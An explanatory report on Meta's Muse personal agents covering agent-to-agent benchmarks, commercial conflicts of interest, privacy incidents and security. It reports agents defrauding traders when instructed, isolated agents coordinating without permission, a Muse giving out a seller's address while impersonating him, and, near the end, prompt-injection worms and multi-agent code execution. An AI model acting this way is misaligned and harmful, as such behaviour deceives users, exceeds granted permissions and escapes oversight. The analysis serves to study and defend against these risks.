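How an agent talked about difficulty affected the others. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own difficulties or constraints in 6.3% of the messages the researchers checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models. When some appointments were harder to move than others, its users had more unnecessary disruption than any other model's users. If Carla's Muse didn't say how hard it would be to free up her Wednesday, the other two might choose that evening without realizing how much trouble it would cause her.

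The agents did keep people's reasons private. Some slots had labels such as an intake appointment at an eating disorder clinic, and Zou and colleagues found no agent that passed one on in the main test. But their agents didn't lie to each other, and nobody was trying to trick them.

These results support having agents cooperate, but not necessarily through free conversation. Because Meta runs every Muse, it could have them exchange availability in a fixed format and use the language model only to understand what Ana wants and handle unusual cases. All seven models were available by May 2026, so they are about seven months old or older, and one was a smaller, cheaper version of its maker's main model. Newer models would probably fail less often, but a program that adds up three numbers would still cost much less to run.

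### Agents that haggle and resell

An agent can complete a task and still get a bad result. In May 2026, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* reported tests in which four models bought a product from a seller's agent and scheduled meetings for a user whose preferences were the opposite of the other side's. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree. They closed almost every deal and booked almost every meeting.

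The researchers then scored how much of the available benefit each agent had won for its user. For a purchase, the score is

(buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

If a bike's owner would accept $250 and the buyer would pay up to $300, a price of $290 scores 0.2 and a price of $300 scores zero. All four models averaged at or near zero, so their users paid close to the most they were willing to pay. The agents did better at scheduling meetings but still scored below the midpoint on average. Explicitly telling them to work for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely raised GPT-4.1's.

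Poor haggling isn't strictly evidence against Zuckerberg's plan. If the bike sells at any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, the two gain $50 in total, however they split it. But people will stop using an agent that always pays the maximum, and a network depends on keeping its users.

The weakness may come from training models to be agreeable assistants. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for the share it wins and not just for reaching an agreement. If the Muses on both sides had this training, their advantages would largely cancel out, and some sales might fail because neither agent would give way.

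*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment with newer models and many more agents. The researchers built a secondhand market that works much like Facebook Marketplace. Each of the 100 agents acted for a different invented person, with goods and prices from real eBay listings. The agents could post listings, send photos, haggle, ship items and rate each other. They had instructions to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. The researchers ran the market for 30 simulated days, once each with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini.

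Depending on the model, 75% to 83% of the deals the agents agreed on counted as completed after a check that assumed buyers would reject missing or misdescribed goods whenever they inspected them. Another 13% to 17% counted as rejected because of such problems. However, between 32% and 54% of all agreed deals were completed but involved at least one safety failure, such as confirming a purchase before the delivery date or sharing personal details.

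In the GPT-5.5 market, the failure that agents most often carried through was promising one item to several buyers. People sometimes do this too, and Wang and colleagues had no human traders for comparison. The market's design made the mistake easy because accepting an offer did not reserve the item. If Facebook Marketplace marked an item as taken once a Muse accepted an offer, most of these conflicts would disappear.

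In further week-long runs, Wang and colleagues put 20 of the agents under pressure by telling them to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three. Across five models, the number of agreed deals rose by about a third, from 1,457 to 1,921, but attempts to promise the same item twice rose by half, from 71 to 107. Anyone who counted only deals would therefore have seen an improvement.

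Wang and colleagues also told the 20 agents to cheat other traders. The share of their sales in which the item was missing or worse than described rose from 15% to 33%. For GPT-5.4 the share reached 55%, while for the newer GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13% to 16%. The fraud barely showed in the market's own records, which listed 83% of deals as completed, compared with 86% without the instruction.

Inspecting the goods removed most of the reward for cheating. Without inspections, instructions to cheat raised the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. The increase was only from $17.65 to $18.18 when the researchers excluded sales that an inspection would have stopped. This suggests that rules about reserving, inspecting and paying for goods could matter as much to Meta as a better model.

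BazaarBench tested GPT-5.5, which is a generation behind the OpenAI models on sale in December 2026, so its results are much more current than those of Microsoft's restaurant experiment. They give mixed support to the idea that stronger models will solve these problems. GPT-5.5 mostly ignored the instruction to cheat, but under ordinary instructions it still carried through 15 double promises. The weaker GPT-OSS-120B carried through four, though it made about half as many sales. Better models may also create new problems. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) reports that the more capable models it tested did tasks better but leaked more personal information.

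Simulated owners can't complain about a bad deal or change their minds. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded real goods on behalf of real people, avoided that problem but lasted only a week.

### Moltbook

Agents have also interacted in large numbers outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026 and that Meta later bought. Like users of the discussion site Reddit, the agents post, comment and vote in communities devoted to particular topics. The homepage soon listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). On those figures, at least 1.3 million agents had never written a post.

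Some of the activity looks social. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, picked up the norms of their communities and enforced them on others. But attention was concentrated on a small share of posts. The top 10% received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to an earlier analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that most of the interaction may have been a shallow imitation of how people behave online, without sustained exchange, although agents could also have social habits unlike human ones.

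Readers had no reliable way to tell how much of this the agents started themselves. People had to post through an agent such as OpenClaw, as *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains, but an owner could tell the agent what to write. The business site Founded reports that security flaws also let humans pose as agents and publish fake posts. The security company Wiz, which found an exposed database containing millions of access keys, called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control," according to the references in *Form Without Function* (2026).

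Even if every post had been genuine, Moltbook would provide little evidence about whether agents get more done together. An agent that reads another's advice on sorting email might sort its owner's email better the next day. That would be a real benefit of a network, but upvotes and shared norms don't measure it. The agents on Moltbook also didn't have to agree on anything, whereas three Muses arranging a dinner have to settle on the same evening.

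Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026) but did not disclose the price. Moltbook's founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division. A Meta spokesperson praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" (Ars Technica, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network*, 2026). In the same statement, Meta predicted "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" (Associated Press, 2026).

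That last phrase is very close to what Zuckerberg said about the Muse network seven months later. Such a network also lacks a directory, and Ana's Muse needs some way to find Ben's. Meta therefore seems to have bought Moltbook mostly for its founders and their work on connecting agents, and was probably thinking about this well before it launched Muse. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether Muse uses any of Moltbook's technology.

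Agents can cooperate when nobody wants them to. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated without permission.

### What Muse itself could show

Meta doesn't appear to have published results from tasks that two people's Muses did together, and Instinct doesn't appear to have published a success rate for its agents.

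Meta could collect some useful numbers without a network. It could report what share of requests to Muse involve another person, and how often that person also has a Muse. It could also compare how often Muse succeeds when it deals with a company through the Personal Agent Protocol with how often it succeeds by clicking through the company's website. Companies that adopt the protocol may also have better websites, so the fairest comparison would use both methods on the same company.

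To test cooperation between people, Meta would have to give the feature to whole groups of friends at once, since Ana gains nothing from it if Ben doesn't have it. It could pick some groups at random and compare them with similar groups whose Muses still worked alone. It should measure how many dinners took place, how long they took to arrange and how many times people had to step in. Counting only the invitations agents sent would measure activity instead of outcomes, a mistake that was also easy to make with the market in BazaarBench.

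Testing the claim about size would take longer. Meta could compare towns where one adult in thirty has a Muse with towns where one in three does, and see whether people get more from each Muse in the second group. The towns would differ in other ways, such as income and age, so Meta would also need to follow the same towns as more people there started using Muse.

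## Whose interests a Muse would serve

Newer models will probably haggle better than the ones in those experiments, but a Muse that haggles well helps Ana only if it bargains in her interest. Meta runs her Muse, sells advertising to the shops her Muse deals with, and plans to charge those shops when Muse closes a sale. Most users will pay Meta nothing, so the businesses on the other side of the deal would provide much of Meta's income from Muse.

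### The argument from the fee

In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) compares a personal agent to a butler who stands between someone and everything they buy. Azhar likes such agents, and has one built on OpenClaw that chases refunds and books restaurants, but objects to them earning fees from merchants. Azhar books flights directly with the airline and most hotels through Hotels.com, but Meta has a partnership with Expedia and, by Azhar's account, earns money from it. Azhar writes that "the butler's loyalty can't be in two places" and predicts that it will go to whoever pays.

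The flight is the better example because Hotels.com and Expedia belong to the same group. Expedia and the airline may well charge the same fare, so a Muse that chose Expedia for its fee would look no worse on the day of the booking. The difference would appear if the airline canceled the flight and the traveler had to get a refund through Expedia.

*Get An Agent Who Works For You* (Battelle, 2026) urges readers not to use the big platforms' agents, arguing that Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple all turn what people do on their services into advertising products. Azhar is more hopeful about Apple because it sells expensive phones and doesn't need referral fees from a travel site. Azhar more usefully predicts that trouble will show up in purchases where some sellers pay the agent's maker and others don't. Both writers describe an incentive, but neither shows that Muse has acted on it.

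Users may not be able to escape other people's interests altogether. *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* says that software, hardware and network services all "reliably embed the interests of those that create them." Even someone who runs OpenClaw at home usually relies on a company's model. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for agents that users control, which would need computing and capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. The Personal Agent Protocol provides some of the open standards. Users of such agents would still have to pay for the tokens that Meta gives away.

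### What a fee rewards

The main reply is Reece's point that a fee rewards Meta for finished jobs, while ads reward it for holding people's attention. Shoppers don't get neutral advice today either. Azhar notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from ads in a year, mostly from sponsored listings. A slightly biased Muse could still serve people better than results where sellers have bought the top places.

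This reply works best when someone already knows what they want to buy, and is weaker when they would be better off buying nothing. Azhar mentions an early user who asked Muse to claim compensation for a delayed Delta flight and had $250 in credit five minutes later. That did the user more good than most shopping would, but it gave Meta no sale to charge for. Meta would also have no sale to charge for if Muse canceled a gym membership or told someone that last year's coat was good enough.

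Muse also messages people first, and an incentive to sell could matter more in those messages. When Muse offers to order Halloween costumes, Meta earns a fee if the parent accepts and nothing if the children wear last year's. Each suggestion might be reasonable, so a parent would struggle to notice if Muse suggested buying things a little too often. Zuckerberg has promised that Muse will make people money, but it will do that for a given person only if it saves or earns them more than it persuades them to spend on things they would otherwise have skipped.

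### One coat from two sellers

A fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer the sellers who pay it. Suppose two shops sell the same coat with the same delivery and returns. The first charges $195 and pays Meta nothing. The second charges $200 and pays Meta an illustrative 2% fee, or $4. An agent working purely for the buyer would pick the first shop. If it picks the second, the buyer pays $5 more and Meta earns $4.

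Let *w* be the weight the agent gives to a dollar for Meta, compared with a dollar for her. It chooses the second shop if

*w* × fee > difference in price.

With a $4 fee and a $5 price difference, the agent would steer the buyer only if *w* were above 1.25, so an agent that cared equally about Meta and the buyer would still choose correctly. If the difference is only $1, any *w* above 0.25 is enough. Steering is therefore most likely when prices are close, which is also when the buyer is least likely to check.

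If Muse picked a shop that pays over one that is a dollar cheaper, most buyers wouldn't mind losing the dollar, but the cheaper shop would lose the whole sale. Across ten million purchases of $200, buyers would lose $10 million in total, and about $2 billion in sales would go to the shops that pay.

If both shops paid 2%, Meta would earn $3.90 from one and $4 from the other, a difference that would give it little reason to steer buyers. A uniform fee would therefore remove most of the conflict over which seller to choose, though Meta would still gain from extra purchases. But Meta can presumably charge only businesses that have an agreement with it. When Muse books a room through a guesthouse's website, the owner may not know that an agent made the booking. As long as Muse shops on the open web, it will have to choose between sellers who pay Meta and sellers who don't.

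Real choices are also harder to check, because the products usually differ. In *AI agents could shift market power towards consumers*, Neely (2026) points out that agents compare price and specifications easily but struggle with durability and service. When an agent has to use its judgment, a preference for sellers who pay would be difficult to detect.

Neely also cites a preliminary finding that agents with the same instructions booked the same Manhattan hotel in up to 100% of test sessions. If millions of Muses chose as uniformly, the hotel they ranked first would get nearly all their bookings. Hotels would then pay a great deal for that rank, and Meta could sell it to them.

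### How Muse chooses sellers now

Meta doesn't appear to have said how Muse ranks sellers, whether sellers can pay for a better position, or whether Muse will tell users which sellers pay a fee. In its launch announcement, Meta promised that each person "stays in control of their Muse," but according to the same sentence, this means deciding how much access it gets. Zuckerberg has been open about the fee, but a buyer would still need to know about it when Muse recommends a shop.

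The best evidence on ranking is a file of shopping instructions. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, says it extracted the file from Muse on 25 September. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse's first instruction is to save the shopper money. Muse searches Meta's own product catalog and, by default, no more than three stores on the open web. It then drops anything that doesn't match the request, looks low quality, or costs far more or less than usual. Under the instructions, it is "imperative" that the top five products come from well-known merchants or websites.

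These rules favor famous sellers whether or not they pay Meta. If a new shop offered the green coat for $120, Muse might discard the offer as suspiciously cheap. That would protect the buyer from a fake, but cost her at least $75 if the shop was honest. Rijo thinks a department store's own staff would make most of the same choices. In *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery*, Neely (2026) answers that a platform's rule is "not neutral just because it runs automatically." Shops that aren't among the three Muse picks never learn that they lost a customer, and Neely also stresses that the reporting doesn't explain how Muse picks those three.

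Meta's catalog has the clear advantage that people can buy its products without leaving the chat. But a small test by Profound suggests that Muse doesn't simply favor the catalog. Profound gave one Muse account 50 shopping requests, all from a single retail category. On a typical request, the catalog returned about 60 products and the web search returned four, but Muse showed four products from the web and two from the catalog.

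Profound cautions that the test was exploratory and that Meta may have changed the file since. The test and the file also date from when the fee was still a plan, so they can't show how a fee affects Muse's choices, but they do provide a baseline. If Profound repeated the 50 requests after Meta began charging and found that sellers who pay had moved up without cutting their prices, that would be evidence of steering.

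The stores have their own interests. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. If Walmart left its cheapest good toaster off the list, even a Muse that served only the shopper would miss it.

### Who gains from an open protocol

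In October, Neely argued that open standards like the Personal Agent Protocol rarely make money themselves. In Neely's account, the money goes to whoever controls four things around the standard: how agents find companies, the default permissions, access to what happens in each session, and liability for mistakes. A protocol can therefore be "free to adopt and still be expensive to rely on."

Version 1.0 of the protocol, released five weeks later, supports only part of this argument. Each company publishes its own file and defines its own permissions, so Meta can't demand payment for a listing or set a hotel's defaults. But the file is useful only once an agent visits the site, and Muse selects which sites to visit. The protocol doesn't limit Muse's shortlist, which gives Meta its power over how customers find companies.

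Neely's third point is that a company that could see sessions across many businesses would learn things that no single business knows. For example, if a traveler's Muse had found three hotels full, a fourth hotel would want to know that before quoting a price. On the fourth point, Neely notes that the protocol covers which agents get in but doesn't settle who is responsible for their mistakes.

The protocol could also help keep Muse working in its user's interest. According to the Personal Agent Protocol's website, users can bring the agent of their choice, so someone who caught Muse overpaying for coats could send a different agent to the same shops. In a closed network, Ben's and Carla's Muses would deal only with other Muses, so Ana would lose the easy way to arrange dinner with them if she switched to an agent that shopped better. The more useful the network became, the more bias she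 would tolerate before leaving.

### When one agent is stronger

Even a completely loyal Muse could get its user a poor deal if the other side has a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in the office chat software without consulting the employees again.

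The researchers ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the company's smallest. The employees exchanged actual goods based on one all-Opus market, in which the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody learned which version counted until after a survey.

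People using Opus as their agent completed about two more deals than people using Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so such instructions don't seem to make up for a weaker model.

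The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a deal favored neither side, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Among the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A larger study might find a modest preference. Anthropic's volunteers were also trading mostly cheap things with colleagues, so they may have been unusually relaxed about losing a few dollars.

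Muse users will probably have unequal agents too. Osmonbekov reports that Muse will be free unless people want more tokens or more advanced models, and Meta promised subscribers first access to its stronger model, Muse Wonder. On Facebook Marketplace, a subscriber's Muse could sell a bike to a free user's Muse. If the better model gained its user about $2.50 per deal, as in Anthropic's experiment, it would take eight deals a month to cover Meta's $20 monthly plan, and few people trade that often. But if the gain grew in proportion to the price, it would be about $25 on a $200 bike, which is more than the plan costs for a month.

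That probably overstates the advantage for most users. An agent that negotiates better gains nothing when prices are fixed, and Meta's models may be closer to each other in ability than Anthropic's largest and smallest were.

Meta could also prevent the problem, since it runs every Muse. It could use the same model for both sides of a sale between users. Or it could collect each user's limit privately and set the price halfway between the two. If a seller would accept $250 for a bike and the buyer would pay $300, the price would be $275. Users would then have a reason to misstate their limits, which would cause some sales to fail. Either solution would remove a reason to subscribe.

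### Duties of loyalty

US law leaves much of this to Meta. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief from the month before Muse launched, no rule requires an agent's makers to disclose their conflicts of interest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the AI cases the brief describes concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. The FTC's endorsement guidelines call for people to disclose connections that might affect how much weight others give a recommendation. A fee from the recommended shop sounds like such a connection, but nobody yet knows whether regulators will apply the guidelines to agents.

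Disclosure might not help much. If Muse told the woman buying a coat that the $200 shop pays Meta, she would know about the conflict of interest but still not about the coat for $195. Genasci Smith and colleagues make this point about agents in general, because users may never see the options an agent rejected. They want the law to treat the companies behind agents as fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first. Muse could then presumably still earn a fee that Meta disclosed, but choosing the more expensive coat because of the fee would breach that duty. Their brief particularly stresses high-stakes areas such as finance and health care, so the duty might not extend to shopping until later.

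A breach would also be hard to prove from a log of what Muse did. An investigator would need to know which sellers Muse considered, and would ideally repeat the request with the fee removed.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes a similar approach. It would require companies that provide agents to register with the FTC, and it would ban agents from benefiting their provider in ways that harm the user. In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects.

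The United Kingdom's four main digital regulators said in a joint statement in October that existing law already applies to agents, according to Loosemore (2026) in *Latest Agentic Score*. On 16 November, eight days before Muse opened in the country, they published a letter about personal agents that criticized firms for not consistently approaching regulators early or openly. Loosemore wants the government to set separate rules for agents that use public services, because people depend on those services in ways they don't depend on a particular shop.

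A duty of loyalty would be hardest to apply inside Meta's own network. If the woman's Muse haggled with the shop's Business Agent, Meta would be running both agents, and every dollar she saved would come from another Meta customer. Real estate agents who represent both the buyer and the seller have the same conflict, and many US states allow this arrangement only if both clients consent. Keeping the agents on separate machines could stop each from seeing the other's price limit, but Meta would still train both models and could make either one the tougher negotiator.

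## Whether personal data and accounts would be safe

Even if Ana's Muse always bargained in her interest, it could reveal her private information or follow a stranger's instructions. It may have access to her email, saved logins and bank account. It also has information about Ben and Carla, who may never have used Muse.

### What Meta promises

Meta gives each user a virtual machine that it describes as "isolated so that no one else's agent can access it." Meta says the user "decides how much access" Muse gets, and that conversations with Muse stay out of Meta's advertising systems. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) called the protections "first-of-its-kind." *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Meta vice president Sheasha (2026), describes the design at length so that readers can judge how much to trust it.

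Muse's instruction files describe an exception to the isolation, in which agents on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons," according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). A lesson might be that short reminders work better late in the evening. The agent has to remove names and other identifying details before sharing a lesson. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the lessons help improve the product as a whole and don't pass directly from one virtual machine to another.

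Meta's statement about isolation can therefore be accurate even though some information leaves the machine. Privacy depends largely on how well a language model removes identifying details. Deleting Carla's name wouldn't hide her if a lesson still mentioned the only heart surgeon in a small town. Muses already pool some of what they learn through Meta, which is a limited version of the most ambitious network Zuckerberg could have meant.

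Users also have limited control over their data. Ana can tell Muse to forget something, but that doesn't necessarily erase the message where she mentioned it. TIME found that the instructions tell the agent not to mention that "original messages may remain visible in the chat." Ana could think she had deleted a friend's secret while it was still in the chat, where anyone with her phone could read it.

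Meta has said it won't use conversations with Muse to target ads, though it could technically read them. Constantin calls this promise a policy rather than a property of the system. The encrypted version would prevent Meta from reading the conversations, but Meta doesn't appear to have released it by early December. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* explains that Meta does use conversations with its other AI products to target ads. Muse may replace Meta AI on smart glasses, and wearers might not notice which set of rules applied to a question they had just asked.

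The promise covers conversations, but many online shops also report each sale to Meta so that it can measure which ads worked. If Muse bought a coat from one of them, the shop might report the sale to Meta's ad systems even though the conversation never reached them. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it filters out such reports.

The journalist Katie Paul reported at the launch that people can opt out of having Meta train its AI models on their interactions with Muse. People who never look for the setting presumably leave training on.

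### The address in Toronto

In late September, a man named Usman asked about a keyboard that Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He got an immediate reply, agreed on a price and received an address in Toronto. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes what happened next, based on the Guardian's report of 28 September. Usman arrived a few hours later with his wife and daughter and received a message from Robb's account that read "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology.

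Muse had written all of these messages. A day later, Robb himself wrote to Usman for the first time and said he hadn't known about the inquiry, the agreed price or the visit.

The exchange is well documented. Robb posted screenshots, the Guardian read messages from the chat, and both men told the newspaper their side. The dispute is over what Robb had authorized. 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026) reports that he had seen Meta promote Muse as a way to manage Marketplace listings. He had entered his address as the pickup location, but he said he never gave Muse permission to send it to buyers or to accept low offers without asking him.

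David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs wrote that he had contacted Robb, and that when Meta looked into similar complaints, it had repeatedly found that Muse was following the user's direct instructions. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was still investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

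Muse later wrote "I never asked for consent," but this doesn't settle the question. When someone complains, language models readily produce a plausible, often apologetic account of their own behavior. A record of which permission allowed each message would be much better evidence.

Robb and Meta could both be right. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel, the agent that guards Muse's internet connection, checks whether an existing policy covers whatever leaves the virtual machine. If Robb had let Muse answer buyers, Sentinel might have treated a message containing his address like one saying the keyboard was still available. Sellers usually give out a pickup address only after choosing a buyer and a time, but a general permission to reply to buyers wouldn't include that condition.

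No sensible permission would have allowed Robb's Muse to tell Usman that Robb was at home. Usman also thought he was talking to Robb. The Personal Agent Protocol requires agents to identify themselves as AI, but that rule doesn't cover sales between two people. If Usman had been using a Muse too, the two agents might have arranged the visit in seconds without either man reading any of the messages.

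Agents can also do damage when no stranger is involved. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac, according to Axios. Muse runs on a cloud computer, so a user's laptop should be safer, but a Muse agent with permission to change an inbox could still damage its contents.

### A page for everyone

Researchers who examined Muse's instructions found that it keeps a "page" on each person in the user's life. WIRED reported the finding, and Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarizes it. Muse updates the pages every hour with information about relationships and personal history, and looks for ways to strengthen the user's connections.

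According to TIME's own analysis, a page can also record how two people met, what they have in common and what they argue about. The instructions also mention "tensions and alliances" in a group of friends. Muse gathers all this from what the user tells it and the messages and emails it reads. It also keeps notes on the user, including goals the user has never stated and the kinds of prompts that work best. One internal example reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

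Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings. Its spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters most to people, including information about others that they choose to share. That virtually confirms the practice, but the instructions show only what Muse is supposed to record. The actual pages may contain less information or be wrong.

Muse needs some such record to be useful. In Meta's dinner party example, Muse can avoid serving nuts to a guest only if it has a note of the allergy. But it doesn't need a record of which guests have fallen out unless it is also planning the seating. Since Meta plans to earn a fee when Muse completes a sale, notes on which nudges work for each user would also be commercially valuable.

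Meta does let users open the files in Muse's file browser or export a copy. Singleton wrote that Meta wants people to be able to explore how the system works. Few companies show users this much, and this access let journalists check what Muse was doing. Most people probably won't look, though, and someone who appears in another person's files can't open or export them.

### A serious flaw and two unproven reports

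On 22 September, two weeks after the launch, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, reported a serious zero-day in Muse, meaning a security flaw that becomes known before the software's maker has a fix. Meta had been told about it but had not yet commented or released a patch. According to Yildirim, the flaw could have let attackers take over a user's account, and Meta had fixed it by 21 October. No theft through the flaw appears to have been reported.

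A hijacked Muse could do more harm than a hijacked Facebook account, because the attacker might be able to read the owner's email, place orders and write to friends in the owner's name. Running each Muse on a separate virtual machine helps keep an attacker who breaks into one from reaching the others. It helps much less against a flaw in software that every Muse runs, since the same attack may work on every machine.

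Two other reports are still allegations. Yildirim mentions a user who claimed that Muse had analyzed private texts without being asked. The user may have connected the messages and been surprised by what Muse did with them, which would be poor design, or Muse may have read something it had no permission to open, which would be a failure of the access controls. The headline warning in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* concerns the first case, in which people grant broad access and the agent then behaves unexpectedly.

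The other allegation is that Muse exposed bank balances. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* describes reports that balances were exposed across accounts through shared chat links. If users shared a conversation without noticing a balance earlier in it, Meta needs a clearer warning. If Muse put one person's balance into another person's conversation, the isolation between users failed. It isn't yet clear which happened, or whether either did. Many people have linked their bank accounts to Muse, judging by the record traffic that Plaid reported to Meta, so a failure of isolation could affect a lot of them.

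### People who never signed up

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Meta's 3.9 billion users could all contribute to Muse's memory of their friends, family and contacts. That hasn't happened yet, but the Muses already in use hold information about many people who don't have one.

Suppose Ben doesn't use Muse and 150 people have some of his details. If one adult in thirty has a Muse, as in October, the chance that at least one of the 150 has one is 1 − (29/30)¹⁵⁰, or 99%. About 30% of Muse users had connected an outside service, so roughly one adult in a hundred had a Muse with access to more than its own chats and Meta profiles. The chance that at least one of the 150 has a Muse with that wider access is 78%. Both calculations treat Ben's contacts as a random sample of North American adults. Some of the connected services would be calendars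 or shops rather than inboxes.

Ben has very little control over what those Muses record. The table compares his position with Ana's, assuming he relies only on the controls Meta has described.

| Control | Ana, who owns the Muse | Ben, who has a page in it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the page | Opens it in the file browser | Has to ask Ana |
| Deleting something | Tells Muse to forget it | Has to ask Ana |
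| Keeping it out of AI training | Can opt out | Depends on Ana's setting |
| Encryption, once available | Holds the key | Depends on Ana's choice |

Getting his own Muse wouldn't solve this for Ben. He could tell it to forget his allergy, but Ana's Muse would still have a record of it. His choice about training would presumably cover only his own Muse. If one user in five opted out of training and their choices were independent, the chance that all three people at Ana's dinner had opted out would be less than 1%.

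A network would give each Muse more information about other people. At present, Ana's Muse learns about Ben from what she writes and what he has sent her. In a network, Ben's Muse could send hers his free evenings, budget and diet, and he might approve the general purpose without seeing each fact. If he agrees to share these facts to arrange one dinner, Ana's Muse shouldn't be free to keep them for years. It could delete his free evenings the day after the dinner and keep only his allergy, but Ben would need a way to set that condition, and Meta hasn't described one.

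EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may lead people to think AI agents have a duty to act in the user's best interest, which they do not. Ben is in a weaker position than Ana because she is the user in this case. Even a law requiring Meta to act in its users' best interest might not help him.

### Instructions that pass from one agent to the next

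When two Muses talk, each reads text that the other wrote, which creates an opening for prompt injection. For example, a stranger might email Ben hidden instructions that tell his Muse to forward his contacts and to include the same instructions in its next message to each of his friends. If his Muse obeyed, Ana's Muse would receive the instructions from an agent that she had approved.

Meta published its own rule for limiting such attacks in October 2025. Under the "Agents Rule of Two," an agent should combine no more than two of these abilities in a single session until research finds a reliable defense:

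- reading text from sources it can't trust
- seeing private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

Under Meta's rule, an agent that reads messages from outside, has access to private data and can send messages should have a person supervising it, or another reliable check. Ana's Muse does all three when it arranges a dinner, because it reads messages from Ben's Muse, looks at her calendar and writes back. Ana or some other safeguard would therefore have to check what her Muse does, which fits poorly with a network in which billions of agents settle things among themselves.

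Part of Muse's design is based on the same idea. According to SiliconANGLE's account of Sheasha's post, the virtual machine helps keep trusted data away from the internet and from the part of the agent that can take action. This reduces what a malicious message can reach. But arranging the dinner still requires sharing some private information with Ben's Muse, such as a free evening.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, first published in 2024, that an injection could spread between different people's AI assistants without anyone clicking a link. They tested assistants that drafted email replies using old messages. A malicious email made an assistant copy the attacker's text into its reply along with private information. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply and could pass the text on again.

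*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, a 2025 paper by Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, tested malicious web pages on teams of GPT-4o agents, with each team working for one user. The teams ran an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the agents. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection, because one agent's report could lead another to act. Ana's Muse might likewise reject a request on a suspicious web page but accept the same request from Ben's Muse.

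GPT-4o was an old model by December 2026, and Microsoft's simulated market showed that newer models resist attacks better. For leaks that happen without an attacker, the results of the calendar tests and *AgentSocialBench* are less consistent.

Good resistance may still not be enough in a large network. Suppose a compromised Muse writes to *k* contacts, and each one obeys the message and passes it on with probability *p*. Each compromised Muse then compromises *kp* others on average, and the attack grows if

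*kp* > 1.

With 200 contacts, *p* has to exceed only 0.5% for the attack to keep growing. If every Muse resisted 99% of such messages, *kp* would be 2 and the number of new victims would double each round. Starting from one Muse, the twentieth round alone would add about a million victims. If each Muse could write to only five contacts without approval, the attack would need to succeed more than 20% of the time to keep growing.

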